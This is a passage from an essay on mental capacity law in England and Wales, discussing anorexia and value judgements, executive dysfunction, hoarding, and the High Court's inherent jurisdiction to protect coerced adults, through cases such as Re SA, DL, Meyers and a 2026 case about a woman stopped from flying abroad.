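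Luther is a harder case for Gough, and so is a devout Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Her faith may be as fixed as Lucy's wish to be thin, and it may have reshaped her life as thoroughly. Gough allows people to devote themselves to one passion as long as their other attitudes support it and the passion stays sensitive to those attitudes. But Lucy's other attitudes now support her wish too, and it is unclear how an assessor could show that the Witness's faith is more sensitive to her other attitudes than Lucy's wish is to hers. Most parents could not resist the love that stops them abandoning a child, and Gough considers the will to live as a possible counterexample. Excusing these cases because life and children are good things to care about would bring values back into the test.

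Gough also concedes that patients have a reason to claim they could resist when they can't. His proposal is still the best of the procedural answers, because it focuses on how a person's values changed, which relatives and old records can help establish.

If judges and clinicians were measuring only control, they should treat similar losses of control alike. Gough cites Craigie and Davies's finding that judges and clinicians read the test broadly for anorexia but narrowly for alcohol dependence, which they generally do not think removes capacity. Craigie and Davies suspect that this difference reflects social values, since anorexia develops in pursuit of thinness and self-discipline, which society admires. This is plausible, although a starving patient who needs a feeding tube presents a different decision from a drinker who wants to go home.

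### Values that come from an illness

Many clinicians would answer more simply that Lucy's ranking comes from her anorexia, so it is not really hers. In the survey *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* (2008), 72% of respondents agreed that refusing treatment is due to the influence of the anorexia and does not fully reflect the patient's true wishes or personality. This answer explains why C won and E lost, but it requires several assumptions.

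Relying on a diagnosis assumes that we can identify an illness without making value judgments. Freyenhagen and O'Shea point out that diagnostic manuals define disorders partly by how well people function at work and socially, and describe symptoms with words such as "undue", "excessive" and "unreasonable". Psychiatrists once hospitalised people for homosexuality, and Soviet psychiatrists hospitalised dissidents diagnosed with "delusions of reformism". An assessor who relies on a diagnosis therefore relies on the values of whoever wrote the manual. This is a much smaller problem for anorexia, which can kill, than for a diagnosis that describes an unpopular way of living.

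It also assumes that the illness produced the value. Gough objects that many patients chose to lose weight before they became ill, so the illness cannot have caused the original desire. A defender could reply that wanting to lose weight is different from wanting to be thin even if it kills you. Gough finds this contrived, because we normally say that a desire has grown stronger, not that a new one has replaced it. But the reply seems better than he allows, because the assessor is concerned with the ranking of thinness above life, which may well be new.

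Finally, it assumes that a value produced by illness doesn't belong to the person. The patient who wanted to die thin would have disagreed. But the patients interviewed for *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (2010) all thought it right to override a refusal to save a life, and many who had resisted treatment were later grateful. Their views are a good reason to treat people like Lucy, but weaker evidence that such people lacked capacity, because someone can be glad to have survived a choice they had the capacity to make.

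The law also requires assessors to show the inability before they look for its cause. If an assessor says that Lucy cannot weigh the risk of death because her values come from anorexia, the assessor is using the diagnosis to establish both the inability and its cause. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* (2023) reports that critics call this reasoning circular, because it infers incapacity from the presence of anorexia itself. To avoid this, the assessor needs separate evidence of inability, such as a wish to live that the patient cannot take into account when deciding whether to eat.

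### Admitting that the test involves values

Banner thinks assessors should stop looking for a neutral test and recognise the judgements they already make. Some concern beliefs, as with a woman who refused an emergency caesarean because she denied being pregnant. Others concern emotions. For example, a depressed woman may understand that she will die unless a tumour is removed, and may discuss her options sensibly, but not care whether she lives. Judgements about values are the most controversial. Citing the philosopher Jules Holroyd, Banner accepts that there may be no clear standard for separating a pathological value from an unusual religious one.

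She wants clinicians to notice, for instance, that they may give risk statistics more authority than a patient from another culture would, or may underestimate how frightening a routine procedure is. This could make assessors more careful, but she does not offer a rule to replace neutrality, so two careful assessors would still lack a way to settle a disagreement about Lucy.

Freyenhagen and O'Shea want society to choose the values openly. They would require a general ability to recognise what is valuable or reasonable, and would find incapacity only if something systematically distorted that ability. People could still make particular unwise decisions. Public debate would settle which abilities count, with extra weight given to the views of people who have had a mental disorder and those who care for them. Former patients might sit on review panels. Because of psychiatry's past abuses, doctors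 would need very strong reasons to treat someone by force, even someone who lacked capacity.

Freyenhagen and O'Shea note that Grisso and Appelbaum, who designed the MacCAT-T, already make a judgement of this kind. Grisso and Appelbaum wrote that patients who value nothing except thinness show "a considerable distortion of reality", and they count this as impaired appreciation.

Freyenhagen and O'Shea admit that a majority could still impose its prejudices. The new standard would also apply unequally. Because the Act requires an impairment, a healthy person who cared only about thinness would never have to meet it. Openness would make that difference in treatment easier to see, but would not justify it.

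### What judges write

*Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues, 2021) examines the reasons courts give for finding that somebody has or lacks capacity. The researchers searched 407 Court of Protection judgments and 26 from the Court of Appeal, all published up to September 2018, and found 131 in which the judge or an expert had explained why somebody had or lacked capacity. In 73% of these cases, the person lacked capacity for every decision before the court. The researchers sorted 1,416 passages into nine types of reason, placing some passages under more than one. Two of them coded a sample separately and agreed reasonably well for nine categories (kappa = 0.63).

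The table's last column covers only passages in which the judgment tied the reason to one or more of the Act's four abilities. Kim, Kane and colleagues (2021) calculated those percentages in *Broad concepts and messy realities*.

| What the person could or could not do | Share of all passages | Abilities in the Act most often linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp information or concepts | 20% | Understand (90%) |
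| Imagine or think in the abstract | 8% | Use or weigh (55%), understand (45%) |
| Remember | 14% | Understand (59%), retain (45%) |
| Appreciate that information applies to them | 41% | Understand (60%), use or weigh (51%) |
| Value or care about relevant things | 4% | Use or weigh (91%) |
| Think without acting on impulse | 2% | Use or weigh (88%) |
| Reason | 15% | Use or weigh (87%) |
| Give coherent reasons | 4% | Use or weigh (63%), understand (37%) |
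| Express a stable preference | 2% | Communicate (44%), use or weigh (44%) |

In 42% of passages, the judgment did not link the reason to any of the four abilities. Appreciation was the most common reason, although the Act's drafters deliberately left the word out. "Use or weigh" appears in seven of the nine rows, which helps to explain why assessors find it hard to apply.

Only 4% of passages openly concerned what the person valued, but in the five cases about eating disorders the figure was 28% (11 of 40). In one of these cases, the court said that the woman's compulsion to avoid calories had become "the card that trumps all others". Another 60% of the passages in these cases concerned appreciation, mostly insight into the illness. A judge who says that a patient lacks insight may mean that she has a false belief about her weight, or may be objecting to how little she minds dying.

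Kane and colleagues distinguish being unable to value something from having unusual values, and they treat C's refusal of dialysis as an example of unusual values. Their categories describe how courts have made this distinction but cannot show that courts made it correctly. The researchers also relied on the reasons that judges gave, which may differ from the reasons that persuaded those judges. Published judgments are a small and unrepresentative share of all capacity decisions.

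Kim and colleagues, who include the same four researchers, use these findings to answer the critics. They recommend that assessors say which of the Act's four abilities the person lacks, and use "understand" only for grasping information. They also recommend that assessors who rely on "use or weigh" name the specific reason, so that others can check whether the evidence supports it.

*Mental capacity* (Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues, 2023) accepts much of the original charge, agreeing that capacity is partly a social construct and that assessing it involves norms. It compares assessing capacity to deciding whether a young asylum seeker without documents is under 18, which the Court of Appeal has called "a sophisticated and disciplined form of subjective assessment". Since the law requires a yes or no answer, the best an assessor can do is follow a fair process and explain the result. Fogal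 and Schwan would instead replace the concept of capacity in medical ethics with a new measure of patient autonomy.

Written reasons can show when a finding of incapacity depends on a value judgement, though they can't settle which values the law should accept. Suppose that Ines, an invented patient with severe anorexia, refuses tube feeding. If the assessor writes only that she "cannot use or weigh the information because of anorexia", her lawyer has nothing to check. A better assessor might record that Ines wants to be at her sister's wedding in June, agrees that she will probably be dead by April, and on three separate days could not say how she would get to June without eating more. This describes a failure to reason towards her own goal, and her lawyer can put the question to her again. If Ines answers that she would rather die thin than go to the wedding, the assessor can no longer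 rely on that reason. An assessor who still thinks she lacks capacity must then write that she is unable to value her life, and a judge can ask what that means and whether the Act allows it.

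## What if a person answers well but cannot act on the answers?

Ines could not say how she would survive until the wedding, and her assessor could record that as evidence. Other people answer every question well but then don't do what they said they would. Mrs Hale might explain why she should wear an alarm, promise to wear it, and leave it in a drawer from the day she gets home. Perhaps she never liked it and was being polite, or she may have executive dysfunction, an impaired ability to plan, start, stop or adjust her actions.

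Executive dysfunction often follows damage to the frontal lobes. The British Psychological Society's *Parliament and the 'Frontal Lobe Paradox'* (2018) lists strokes, infections, blows to the head, some dementias and long-standing, poorly controlled diabetes among the causes. Damage elsewhere in the brain may also cause it. Ryan-Morgan's *Decisions Decisions Decisions* (2020) cites research that found some degree of the same problems wherever the injury was.

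An interview, including the MacCAT-T, can miss all this because the interviewer does much of what the person can no longer do. The interviewer picks the subject, asks one question at a time and steers the person back when they wander. The room is quiet, and nothing else needs doing. At home Mrs Hale has to notice that it is eight o'clock, turn off the radio, find the alarm and remember why she wanted it, with nobody to prompt her.

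### In the clinic and in the street

The psychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess demonstrated the problem in *Deficits in Strategy Application Following Frontal Lobe Damage in Man* (1991), a study of three people whose head injuries had damaged the front of the brain. In the clinic, all three scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception, and two also did well on a range of tests designed to detect frontal damage.

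Shallice and Burgess then took them to a shopping street for what became known as the Multiple Errands Test. Each patient got a list of simple jobs, such as buying a loaf of bread, finding out a few facts and being at a certain place at a set time. They also had to follow rules, such as spending as little as possible and not entering a shop without buying something. The patients did the jobs inefficiently and broke more rules than healthy volunteers did.

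They also struggled with a desk test that gave them 15 minutes to divide among six easy tasks, and typically spent too long on one. So a clinic can detect the problem if the test leaves people to organise themselves. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They concluded that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind later unless something around them reminded them.

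The three patients show that someone can be intelligent, articulate and willing, and still not do what they set out to do, though three is too few to show how common this is.

### The frontal lobe paradox

Neuropsychologists call this gap between good answers and poor everyday functioning the frontal lobe paradox. In 2018 Melanie George and Sam Gilbert applied it to the Act. They warned that patients can suffer "disastrous consequences" when assessors ignore it. Enfield Council quotes this warning for its staff in its *Executive Capacity 7 Minute Briefing*.

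The British Psychological Society, whose delegation to Parliament that year included both of them, described how this happens. A council social worker, often with little or no training in brain injury, visits alone for a short conversation about whether someone needs care. The person speaks fluently and insists that they can manage. They believe this because the injury has also damaged the parts of the brain they use to monitor their own performance. The social worker concludes that they have capacity to decline help, and the help stops. The society wanted social workers to be trained before they assessed anyone, and every assessment to cover how the person copes with important everyday tasks, using occupational therapists' results and relatives' accounts.

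The society said the problem was more common than people imagine, but gave no figure. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes it as affecting a subset of patients with frontal damage, so an assessor cannot tell from a brain scan whether a particular person has it. The idea is also easy to abuse. If assessors disregard good answers and treat denying a problem as a symptom, nothing a person with a brain injury says can show that they are able to decide. Evidence about what they actually do is therefore as important for protecting their freedom as their health.

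For *Clinical assessment of decision-making capacity in acquired brain injury with personality change* (2017), the psychiatrist Gareth Owen and his colleagues interviewed six such patients in depth. Some could describe their difficulties, but this awareness was not always "online", meaning that they did not draw on it while deciding. A man might tell his doctor that he spends impulsively, then buy a motorbike an hour later without thinking of this. They argued that people without online awareness may be unable to use or weigh the relevant information for some decisions. Unlike those who distrust interviews altogether, they thought a skilled interviewer could detect this problem by asking the right questions.

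### Comparing words with conduct

Capacity under the Act is the ability to make a decision. Someone who decides to climb the stairs but is physically unable to do so has still made a decision, so failing to act does not in itself show incapacity. The failure matters because it affects what will happen next, which is part of the relevant information. For example, a man who declines carers because he intends to cook for himself needs to be able to take into account that he has not cooked since March. If he cannot, he is unable to use an important fact about the decision.

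Community Care's *Executive functioning and the Mental Capacity Act 2005* points out that neither the Act nor its Code mentions "executive capacity". Judges have nonetheless recognised the problem. MacDonald J considered executive dysfunction in *TB v KB and LH* (2019), according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Executive function*. That case concerned capacity to conduct court proceedings, a task that lasts for months and needs much planning. Cobb J dealt with executive functioning in *A Local Authority v AW* (2020).

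The practice guidance *Executive function and mental capacity practice considerations* (2025) tells staff to combine interviews with observation and accounts from people who know the person, in what it calls a "3D" assessment. One interview will rarely be enough. The guidance treats repeated mismatches between a person's words and actions as a possible sign of executive dysfunction if the person also cannot explain them. Staff should then discuss the mismatch with the person to see how they understand it.

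To lack capacity under the Act, a person must be unable to decide "at the material time". In *When mental capacity assessments must delve beneath what people say*, Cameron and Codling object that professionals often take this to mean the time of the interview. For some decisions, it should also include the moment when the person has to carry the decision out.

39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2025) describes a 2025 case in which an expert witness, Dr Ince, took this approach to a different person known as AW. He thought AW could generally decide about contact with other people, but could not use or weigh the information during predictable episodes set off by particular triggers. With support, AW could mostly avoid these episodes, and any that happened would be short. This is a much narrower finding than saying AW could never decide whom to see.

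### Must people know what is wrong with them?

CT, a man in his fifties, had a head injury at 12 and now has epilepsy, drug dependence and dysexecutive syndrome (executive dysfunction). For years he alternated between sleeping on the street and staying in hospital. In 2024 he wanted to leave hospital and return to the street. Theis (2025), in *CT (Capacity), Re*, lists nine assessments over nine months of his capacity to decide about care and where to live. Five found that he lacked capacity and three found that he had it. In the ninth, two doctors and a social work manager saw him together and disagreed. Across the nine assessments, the doctors found that he lacked capacity, while the council's assessors and an independent social worker found that he had it.

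George and Gilbert would probably suspect that the social workers had trusted CT's fluency in conversation. But by the hearing, CT had changed his mind about living on the street and gave reasons. He told one assessor, "I can't do that. I can't do anything without help."

Judge Beckley added CT's mental impairments, and their effect on his decisions, to the list of relevant information. He thought CT could not use or weigh this information, so he found that CT lacked capacity. CT's lawyer argued on appeal that this was circular, since it meant CT's impairment prevented him from weighing that same impairment, and that anyone with a similar condition would fail. Nobody had told CT that he needed to know these things or helped him to understand them. The council supported the appeal, and Theis allowed it.

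An assessor can avoid circular reasoning by asking about events instead of diagnoses. CT need not accept that he has dysexecutive syndrome. But if he has walked out of several placements and fallen ill each time, the assessor can fairly ask him what he thinks will happen if he leaves this one.

### Hoarding

With hoarding, visitors can see the same mismatch between what a person says and what she does. *Hoarding behaviour and social care support* (Caerwynt and Deerfield, 2026) defines hoarding as accumulating so many possessions that they threaten one's safety, while being unable to throw them away. A woman may agree on Monday that the newspapers on her cooker are dangerous, then on Tuesday send away the people who came to move them.

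In *AC and GC* (2022), AC was 92 and had Alzheimer's disease and brain damage from alcohol. Her son GC, who lived with her, had Asperger's, anxiety, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder, according to Spencer-Lane's *Self neglect, hoarding, executive functioning and the law* (2024). Both had been diagnosed with hoarding disorder. The council wanted them out of the house so that it could be cleaned. Judge Clayton held that someone deciding about their belongings needs to understand, among other things, whether they can still sleep in the bedroom and cook in the kitchen, and whether the piles could cause a fire. She found that neither could make this decision, but she thought the risks of letting AC go home for a trial period were manageable, as Local Government Lawyer's *Hoarding and mental capacity* reports.

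Her list also included whether clearing a hazardous quantity of things is desirable on a "normal" evaluation of their usefulness. An assessor can check the other items, which concern fires and blocked doors. To meet this one, the hoarder must value old newspapers roughly as other people do, which is hard to reconcile with the right to make an unwise decision.

Courts have had few chances to refine the list. Even with *Nottingham City Council v CD* (2026), there are still few reported hoarding cases, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *December 2026 39 Essex Chambers Mental Capacity Report now out* (2026). Most people who hoard will never be the subject of a court case, and *Executive dysfunction and hoarding disorder*, a commentary by the law firm Anthony Collins on a fatal house fire, says that hoarding disorder does not usually mean that someone lacks capacity.

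### Everybody breaks promises

People without any brain injury also fail to do what they say they will. The World Health Organization estimated in 2003 that only about half of patients with long-term illnesses in rich countries take their treatment as prescribed, and nobody proposes to assess the mental capacity of the other half. If assessors treat failures to follow through as evidence of incapacity, they will mostly count them against people who already have a diagnosis, because nobody keeps a record of everyone else's.

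Addiction makes this problem worse. A man who depends on alcohol may sincerely promise every Monday to stop, and still drink every Friday. Courts have generally not thought that alcohol dependence removes capacity. But he has a long record of not doing what he says he will, he can't explain why, and years of drinking may have damaged his frontal lobes. An assessor who wanted to stop him drinking could call his weakness of will executive dysfunction and take the decision away from him.

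Poverty can look like poor planning too. Someone who misses three appointments may have had no money for the bus. Caerwynt and Deerfield report that hoarding is most often diagnosed in people on lower incomes. There could be several reasons, but one is surely that richer people have room to store the same quantity of junk without filling their living space.

The term "executive function" is becoming more common in health and social care, according to *Executive Function* (2024), a practice note for assessors. An assessor new to the term might treat repeated unwise choices as enough to show executive dysfunction, which would bring back the outcome approach under a clinical name.

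These objections rule out treating broken promises as proof of incapacity. They have less force if the assessor must also show that an impairment prevents the person from taking the pattern into account when deciding, even with help. The man who drinks on Fridays often knows that he will, and may say so. But craving might push that knowledge out of his mind when he needs it, much as a brain injury can, and assessors have no reliable test of whether he could have resisted.

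### Two people who miss their insulin

Nina and Tom are hypothetical patients in their forties with type 1 diabetes. Each had a frontal lobe injury in a road accident two years ago. Both can explain that missing insulin could kill them, and they promise to inject four times a day. Yet each has been in hospital three times since March after missing doses, and both now refuse daily visits from a nurse. They have food, a working fridge and plenty of insulin, so lack of money doesn't explain the missed doses.

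The nurse spends two weeks finding out more.

| What the nurse does | Nina | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about yesterday's missed dose | "I was on shift. If my sugar drops I could pass out by the fryers." | "Did I miss it? I thought I'd done it." |
| Shows them the record of missed doses | "I know. It's always the lunchtime one." | "Bad month. I'll do it from now on." He said the same in April, May and June. |
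| Sets an alarm on their phone | She deletes it. | He likes the idea, silences it when it rings and carries on watching television. |
| Offers them the pen at lunchtime | "Not till I've finished work." | He injects at once. |
| Asks about things they enjoy | She never misses choir. | He keeps missing darts matches he was looking forward to. |
| Asks what will happen without visits | "I'll skip some. I might end up back in here." | "Nothing. I'll take it." |

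Nina will not take the lunchtime dose. She has a reason, she predicts her own behaviour accurately, and she organises the rest of her life well enough. Her promise was untrue, probably because she was tired of arguing. She has capacity to refuse the visits, and her doctor could help her more by adjusting her doses to fit her shifts.

Tom's failures to act don't serve any aim of his, and he also fails to do things he enjoys. He injects willingly when someone hands him the pen. His sister says he managed his insulin for twenty years before the accident, which suggests that the injury is the cause. This evidence would not show incapacity if he could take his missed doses into account when deciding. But he refuses the visits because he believes he will inject without them, and three conversations about the record have not changed that belief. He probably lacks capacity to make this decision.

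If Tom had said, "I never remember, so you'd better send someone," he would have capacity to decide about the visits, though he would be no better at remembering his insulin.

Suppose he says this on Monday, and on Thursday tells the nurse at the door that he doesn't need her. People are allowed to change their minds, so one refusal proves little. The following Monday, the nurse could ask him to record a warning to himself, then play it to him on Thursday before he answers. If he listens and lets her in, he has made the decision with support. If he hears the warning week after week and still sends her away because he is sure he will remember today, she has good evidence that he loses the knowledge when he needs it.

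## Can an adult who has capacity still be protected?

Tom's injury kept him from using what he knew, but another person can do the same to someone with no injury. Suppose that Joan, who is 80 and has a clear mind, tells her doctor that she is moving into a care home. She understands what she is giving up and doesn't want to go, but her nephew wants her house and has threatened to make her life miserable if she stays. Joan passes the Act's test, and her fear of him does not count as an impairment, so the Act gives nobody the power to step in.

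The High Court can sometimes protect an adult who has capacity. It does so under its inherent jurisdiction, a power that comes from the court itself rather than from statute. Lord Donaldson called this jurisdiction "the great safety net" behind all statute law.

### From *Re SA* to *DL*

In *A Local Authority v MA & Ors*, better known as *Re SA*, Munby (2005) had to decide whether the court could continue to protect a young woman who had just turned 18. SA was profoundly deaf and could fully follow only British Sign Language, which neither of her parents could use. The council feared that her family would take her to Pakistan and marry her to a stranger against her wishes. A psychologist found that she had the capacity to marry. She was happy for her parents to find her a husband, as long as she could turn him down and he would live with her in her home town. But she could not grasp that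 immigration officials might refuse him entry, and the psychologist thought it would be extremely easy to mislead her.

Munby let the plans for SA's arranged marriage continue, with conditions. Her parents could not take her abroad or marry her to anyone without her written consent, given in her solicitor's presence after an explanation in sign language. The bridegroom had to agree to live in her home town, and to let her return there within four months of the wedding whether or not he could come too. These conditions bound other people and left the choice of husband to SA, so this use of the power is fairly easy to defend.

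The judgment went well beyond SA. Munby held that the court can act when it finds, or reasonably believes, that a vulnerable adult is:

- under constraint
- subject to coercion or undue influence
- for some other reason unable to choose freely or to give real consent

The other reasons might include deception, illness, exhaustion, shock, pain or drugs. If a dominating relative appeals to affection, duty or religion, very little pressure may be enough. Munby refused to define "vulnerable adult", but he described someone who may be unable to look after themselves or protect themselves from significant harm, or who has a serious disability such as deafness or blindness. Vulnerability makes it more likely that something has taken away the person's free choice, but it does not justify an order on its own.

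He suspected there were few theoretical limits on the orders a judge could make. Judges had already seized passports, issued injunctions against relatives, and arranged for a British official in Dhaka to interview a woman alone to find out what she wanted. They can also make temporary orders while they establish the facts.

When the Act came into force in 2007, one could argue that it had replaced this power. The Court of Appeal settled the point in 2012, in a case about DL, a man in his fifties who lived with his elderly parents. 39 Essex Chambers' *DL v A Local Authority & Others* (2012) summarises the allegations, most of which he disputed: that he was violent and abusive, controlled who could see his parents, pressed his father to sign over the house, and pressed both parents to move his mother into a care home against her wishes. Both parents had capacity when the case began.

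DL's lawyers argued that the court would undermine his parents' autonomy by intervening. Lord Justice McFarlane replied that people in their position need protection "so that they may regain the very autonomy that the appellant rightly prizes". The court upheld *Re SA*. Any order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges should try to free the person to decide before they consider deciding for them.

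Coercion and impairment often occur together, which makes it hard to know which law applies. Pritchard-Jones's *‘Palm Tree Justice’* describes PB, who lived in squalor with her husband and deferred to him even when this put her in danger. A psychiatrist thought she had capacity away from him but might lose it in his presence. The psychiatrist could not say whether the cause was cognitive impairment, her husband's influence or her belief in marriage. The judge eventually decided the case under the Act.

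The power still has prominent critics. Lady Hale, a former president of the Supreme Court, and Professor Rob George have challenged the equivalent power over children, but the Supreme Court did not take up their challenge in a 2026 adoption case. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report May 2026 Childrens Capacity* (2026) infers that the existence of the power over vulnerable adults is also now less in question than its use.

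### The man who wanted to live with his son

Douglas Meyers was 97, blind and diabetic. He shared his bungalow with his son, KF, who took drugs and intimidated carers. One care agency agreed to come back only if the council bought its staff personal safety devices, and it withdrew again after about two weeks. In September 2018 Mr Meyers called an emergency line 15 times in one day. A social worker found him dehydrated, in a room with no mattress and no glass in the patio doors. She spent five hours persuading him to go to a care home.

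He recovered there and regained capacity. He asked to go home to his son, whom he had promised his late wife he would look after. A psychiatrist found him lucid. His social worker was certain that KF was not coercing him, since he had been willing to ask KF to leave. The council accepted that the choice was his and asked the High Court to declare that it had done its duty.

In December 2018, before the judgment in *Southend-On-Sea Borough Council v Meyers* (Hayden, 2019), Hayden ordered Mr Meyers to live in a care home for the time being. The council asked for permission to appeal, and Lord Justice Baker refused. According to Garden Court Chambers' *A Local Authority v BF*, Baker confirmed that the court can sometimes deprive even a person with capacity of their liberty.

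In February 2019 Hayden dropped the requirement to live in the care home, but he forbade Mr Meyers to live with KF anywhere. Mr Meyers could go back to the bungalow once KF was out of it. KF was still there, so lawyers on both sides argued that Mr Meyers would in practice be stuck in the care home. This mattered because, outside emergencies, the European Convention on Human Rights allows detention on this ground only if the person has a genuine mental disorder, and Hayden accepted that Mr Meyers had none. Mr Meyers's lawyer suggested ordering KF to leave instead. Hayden told the council to investigate that, but held that he was restricting Mr Meyers's choices and not his physical liberty. (A court might analyse this differently now. In 2026 the Supreme Court gave a ruling that Family Law's *The world post AGNI* calls a significant turning point in mental capacity law.)

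Hayden had seen no evidence that KF forced his father to do anything. He relied instead on the intensity of their relationship, which he thought had distorted Mr Meyers's sense of love and duty. Mr Meyers said he would rather die because of his son than live without him, and Hayden found this hard to believe of a man so keen to reach 100. But people who love someone dangerous often want both to stay with that person and to live a long life. Hayden treated the remark as a reason to doubt Mr Meyers's decision, although Baker had counted a similar one in KK's favour.

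Mr Meyers had changed his mind about KF more than once, and he might well have died at home. Even so, the ruling is hard to distinguish from an outcome approach. Pritchard-Jones warns that, in the jurisdiction generally, a judge can start from a decision to stay with an abuser, think it unwise, and work back to an inability to decide. She also complains that judges often fail to say which decision the person cannot make. She points out that, in theory, a court could use the power to stop someone buying a goldfish under pressure.

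The barrister David Lock has proposed limiting the power to cases where someone threatens a legal wrong, or where a court could later set the decision aside on established grounds. The limited power would cover DL's father if he had signed over his house under pressure, but probably not Mr Meyers's wish to go home. Pritchard-Jones objects that judges would have to predict which future acts would be unlawful. But without such a limit, the power can be used in cases far removed from coercion. Cooper, a council lawyer, describes an application about a man whom nobody was oppressing. The council relied on his physical and mental illness and chronic alcohol abuse, although he had capacity when last assessed.

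### X and the flight from Heathrow

In October 2026 Hayden dealt with a much more urgent case. X, a mother in her late twenties, had lived in Europe with her husband and young son. In September she fled to England, took advice about divorce and claimed asylum. She said that her husband had controlled her money, strangled her and raped her. No court has tested these allegations. The police then heard that her husband had tracked her devices and given her address to her family. Someone reported that he and X's father had discussed coming to Britain to kill her. *Autonomy “squashed by coercion”*, a case note by Oliver Lewis published by Coercive control and the law, says that police took samples of X's DNA so they could identify her body if she was killed.

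Then, after renewed contact with her husband, X said that she wanted to reconcile with him and be with her son. She booked a flight to the Middle East for the evening of 22 October, to stay with her parents. She told the police that she was going voluntarily, but also said, "I have to go." She never withdrew her account of the abuse.

Hours before the flight, Devon and Cornwall Police applied by telephone to Hayden, the duty judge, for an order to stop X leaving England and Wales for a limited period, with restrictions on her passport. They accepted that she could understand, retain and communicate the relevant information. They did not mention using or weighing it, but she had no known impairment. The order was meant to give her what a detective called "some breathing space". The detective planned to meet her at the airport and encourage her to stay. Hayden made the order.

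A week later X had a lawyer, and the detective reported that she was engaging well with the police and support agencies. X also accepted that the journey would probably have ended in her death, and Hayden agreed. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Protecting autonomy* (2026) quotes him as saying that she had begun to reclaim her autonomy, and that the court had aimed "to restore, rather than to restrict, her ability to make her own choices".

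Anyone who overrides another person's decision can describe it this way. If X had kept asking for her passport, a judge could have concluded that her husband's influence over her was still too strong, so neither her cooperation nor her continued requests would have counted against the order. Her cooperation after a week is only modest evidence, because the authorities could still stop her leaving. Her wish to see her son was also a real reason to travel, whatever threats she had received.

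The evidence from before the order makes a better case for it. X had described the danger herself, consistently and in detail, and she changed her position only after hearing from the man she had described. If she was choosing freely, a short delay did her fairly little harm, while letting her go would probably have been fatal. Because the order was short, people can also test Hayden's description of it as restoring her autonomy. Once it ends, X should be free to fly if she still wants to. If the police could keep renewing it until she gave the answer they wanted, it would not restore her autonomy.

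Judges sometimes refuse to make orders protecting adults who have capacity. Islington council asked the court to stop EF, an 18-year-old with capacity, from travelling to Brazil for six months. She wanted to see a man she had met in a chat room when she was 14 and he was 25. Police had arrested him in England on suspicion of possessing child pornography, Local Government Lawyer reported. The judge refused to stop her from going.

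### Two ideas of autonomy

On one view, people are autonomous when others leave them free to act on their own decisions. John Stuart Mill defended this view in *On Liberty* (1859) but allowed an exception. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain and the man knows about it, Mill thought that others should warn him and let him choose. X knew she was in danger. A follower of Mill could reply that death threats are themselves interference, which the police were trying to counteract, but the order restricted X rather than the people threatening her.

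Other philosophers think that autonomy depends on a person's relationships. Marina Oshana argues that someone who lives under another person's control is not autonomous, even if she is content and accepted the arrangement willingly. On milder versions of this view, people need support from others to develop the confidence to make decisions, and an abuser can wear that confidence away. Both kinds of view can explain how X had capacity but lacked autonomy, since a capacity assessor looks at how a person's mind works and X's problem lay in her situation.

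This seems a more realistic account of life with an abuser, but it gives judges little help in deciding which relationships damage autonomy. Hayden thought that Mr Meyers's bond with his son, KF, had compromised his autonomy. A relational philosopher could just as well say that Mr Meyers's love for KF and his promise to his wife made the choice his own, in which case separating the two men harmed the autonomy that Hayden wanted to protect.

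It may be more useful to ask what happens to the person if they say no. X had reason to think that her husband or family would kill her, whereas Mr Meyers could tell his son to go away, and sometimes did. That difference is a good reason to accept the order about X and to doubt the one about Mr Meyers. Asking this won't identify every victim, since some people have obeyed for so long that nobody needs to threaten them any more.

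### Help without a court order

*The great safety net*, by Brindle, Jawaid and Kennedy, describes the inherent jurisdiction as a last resort, and other steps can be taken first. Under section 42 of the Care Act 2014, an English council must make enquiries, or have someone else make them, if it reasonably suspects that an adult with care needs is experiencing or at risk of abuse or neglect and cannot protect themselves because of those needs. The duty applies whether or not the adult has capacity, and abuse includes financial abuse. But the section gives the council no power to enter a home by force or remove anyone from it.

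If Joan needs help with washing and meals, the council has to find out what is going on under section 42. A social worker could see her without her nephew, tell her that he has no right to the house, and arrange carers so that she does not depend on him. Joan may refuse all this, but the social worker can offer it again next week. X had no known care needs, so section 42 probably did not cover her. She relied on the police.

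It is usually fairer to restrict the abuser than the victim. Controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or close relative has been a crime since 2015, and a judge can also use the inherent jurisdiction against the abuser. Mental Health Law Online's *Wakefield Metropolitan District Council v FH* (2025) summarises the case of a woman in a care home who had capacity but whose husband was abusive. The court forbade him to remove her, or to have direct contact with her without a third party's support. This still limits her freedom, because she cannot choose to see him alone. Such orders also need enforcing. In 2017 a judge banned KF from intimidating carers, but he continued to do so.

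Scotland has comparable powers in a statute, the Adult Support and Protection (Scotland) Act 2007. It covers adults who cannot safeguard their own interests, are at risk of harm, and are more vulnerable to harm because of disability, mental disorder, illness or infirmity. Councils must make inquiries. A sheriff (a local judge) can let the council take the adult somewhere for an assessment or move them to safety for up to seven days, and can ban an abuser from a place for up to six months. If the adult refuses consent, the sheriff can make an order only if there is reason to believe that someone has put undue pressure on them to refuse, and that no step they would agree to could protect them.

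A sheriff could therefore have banned KF from the bungalow if Mr Meyers had agreed. If Mr Meyers had refused, the sheriff would have needed evidence of undue pressure, and Mr Meyers's social worker had found none. These limits address many of Pritchard-Jones's complaints about an undefined power. She notes that people have pressed the Law Commission to consider a statute for England and Wales. But a statute copied from the Scottish Act would probably not have stopped X from boarding her flight, because she had no known illness or disability.

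## What must a person understand to use the internet and social media?

Mr Meyers and X were in danger from people they knew well. People who use the internet may also be in danger from someone they have never met, and they can get into trouble for what they send. In February 2019 Mr Justice Cobb gave two linked judgments, *Re A* and *Re B*, on what people need to understand about these risks to have capacity to use the internet.

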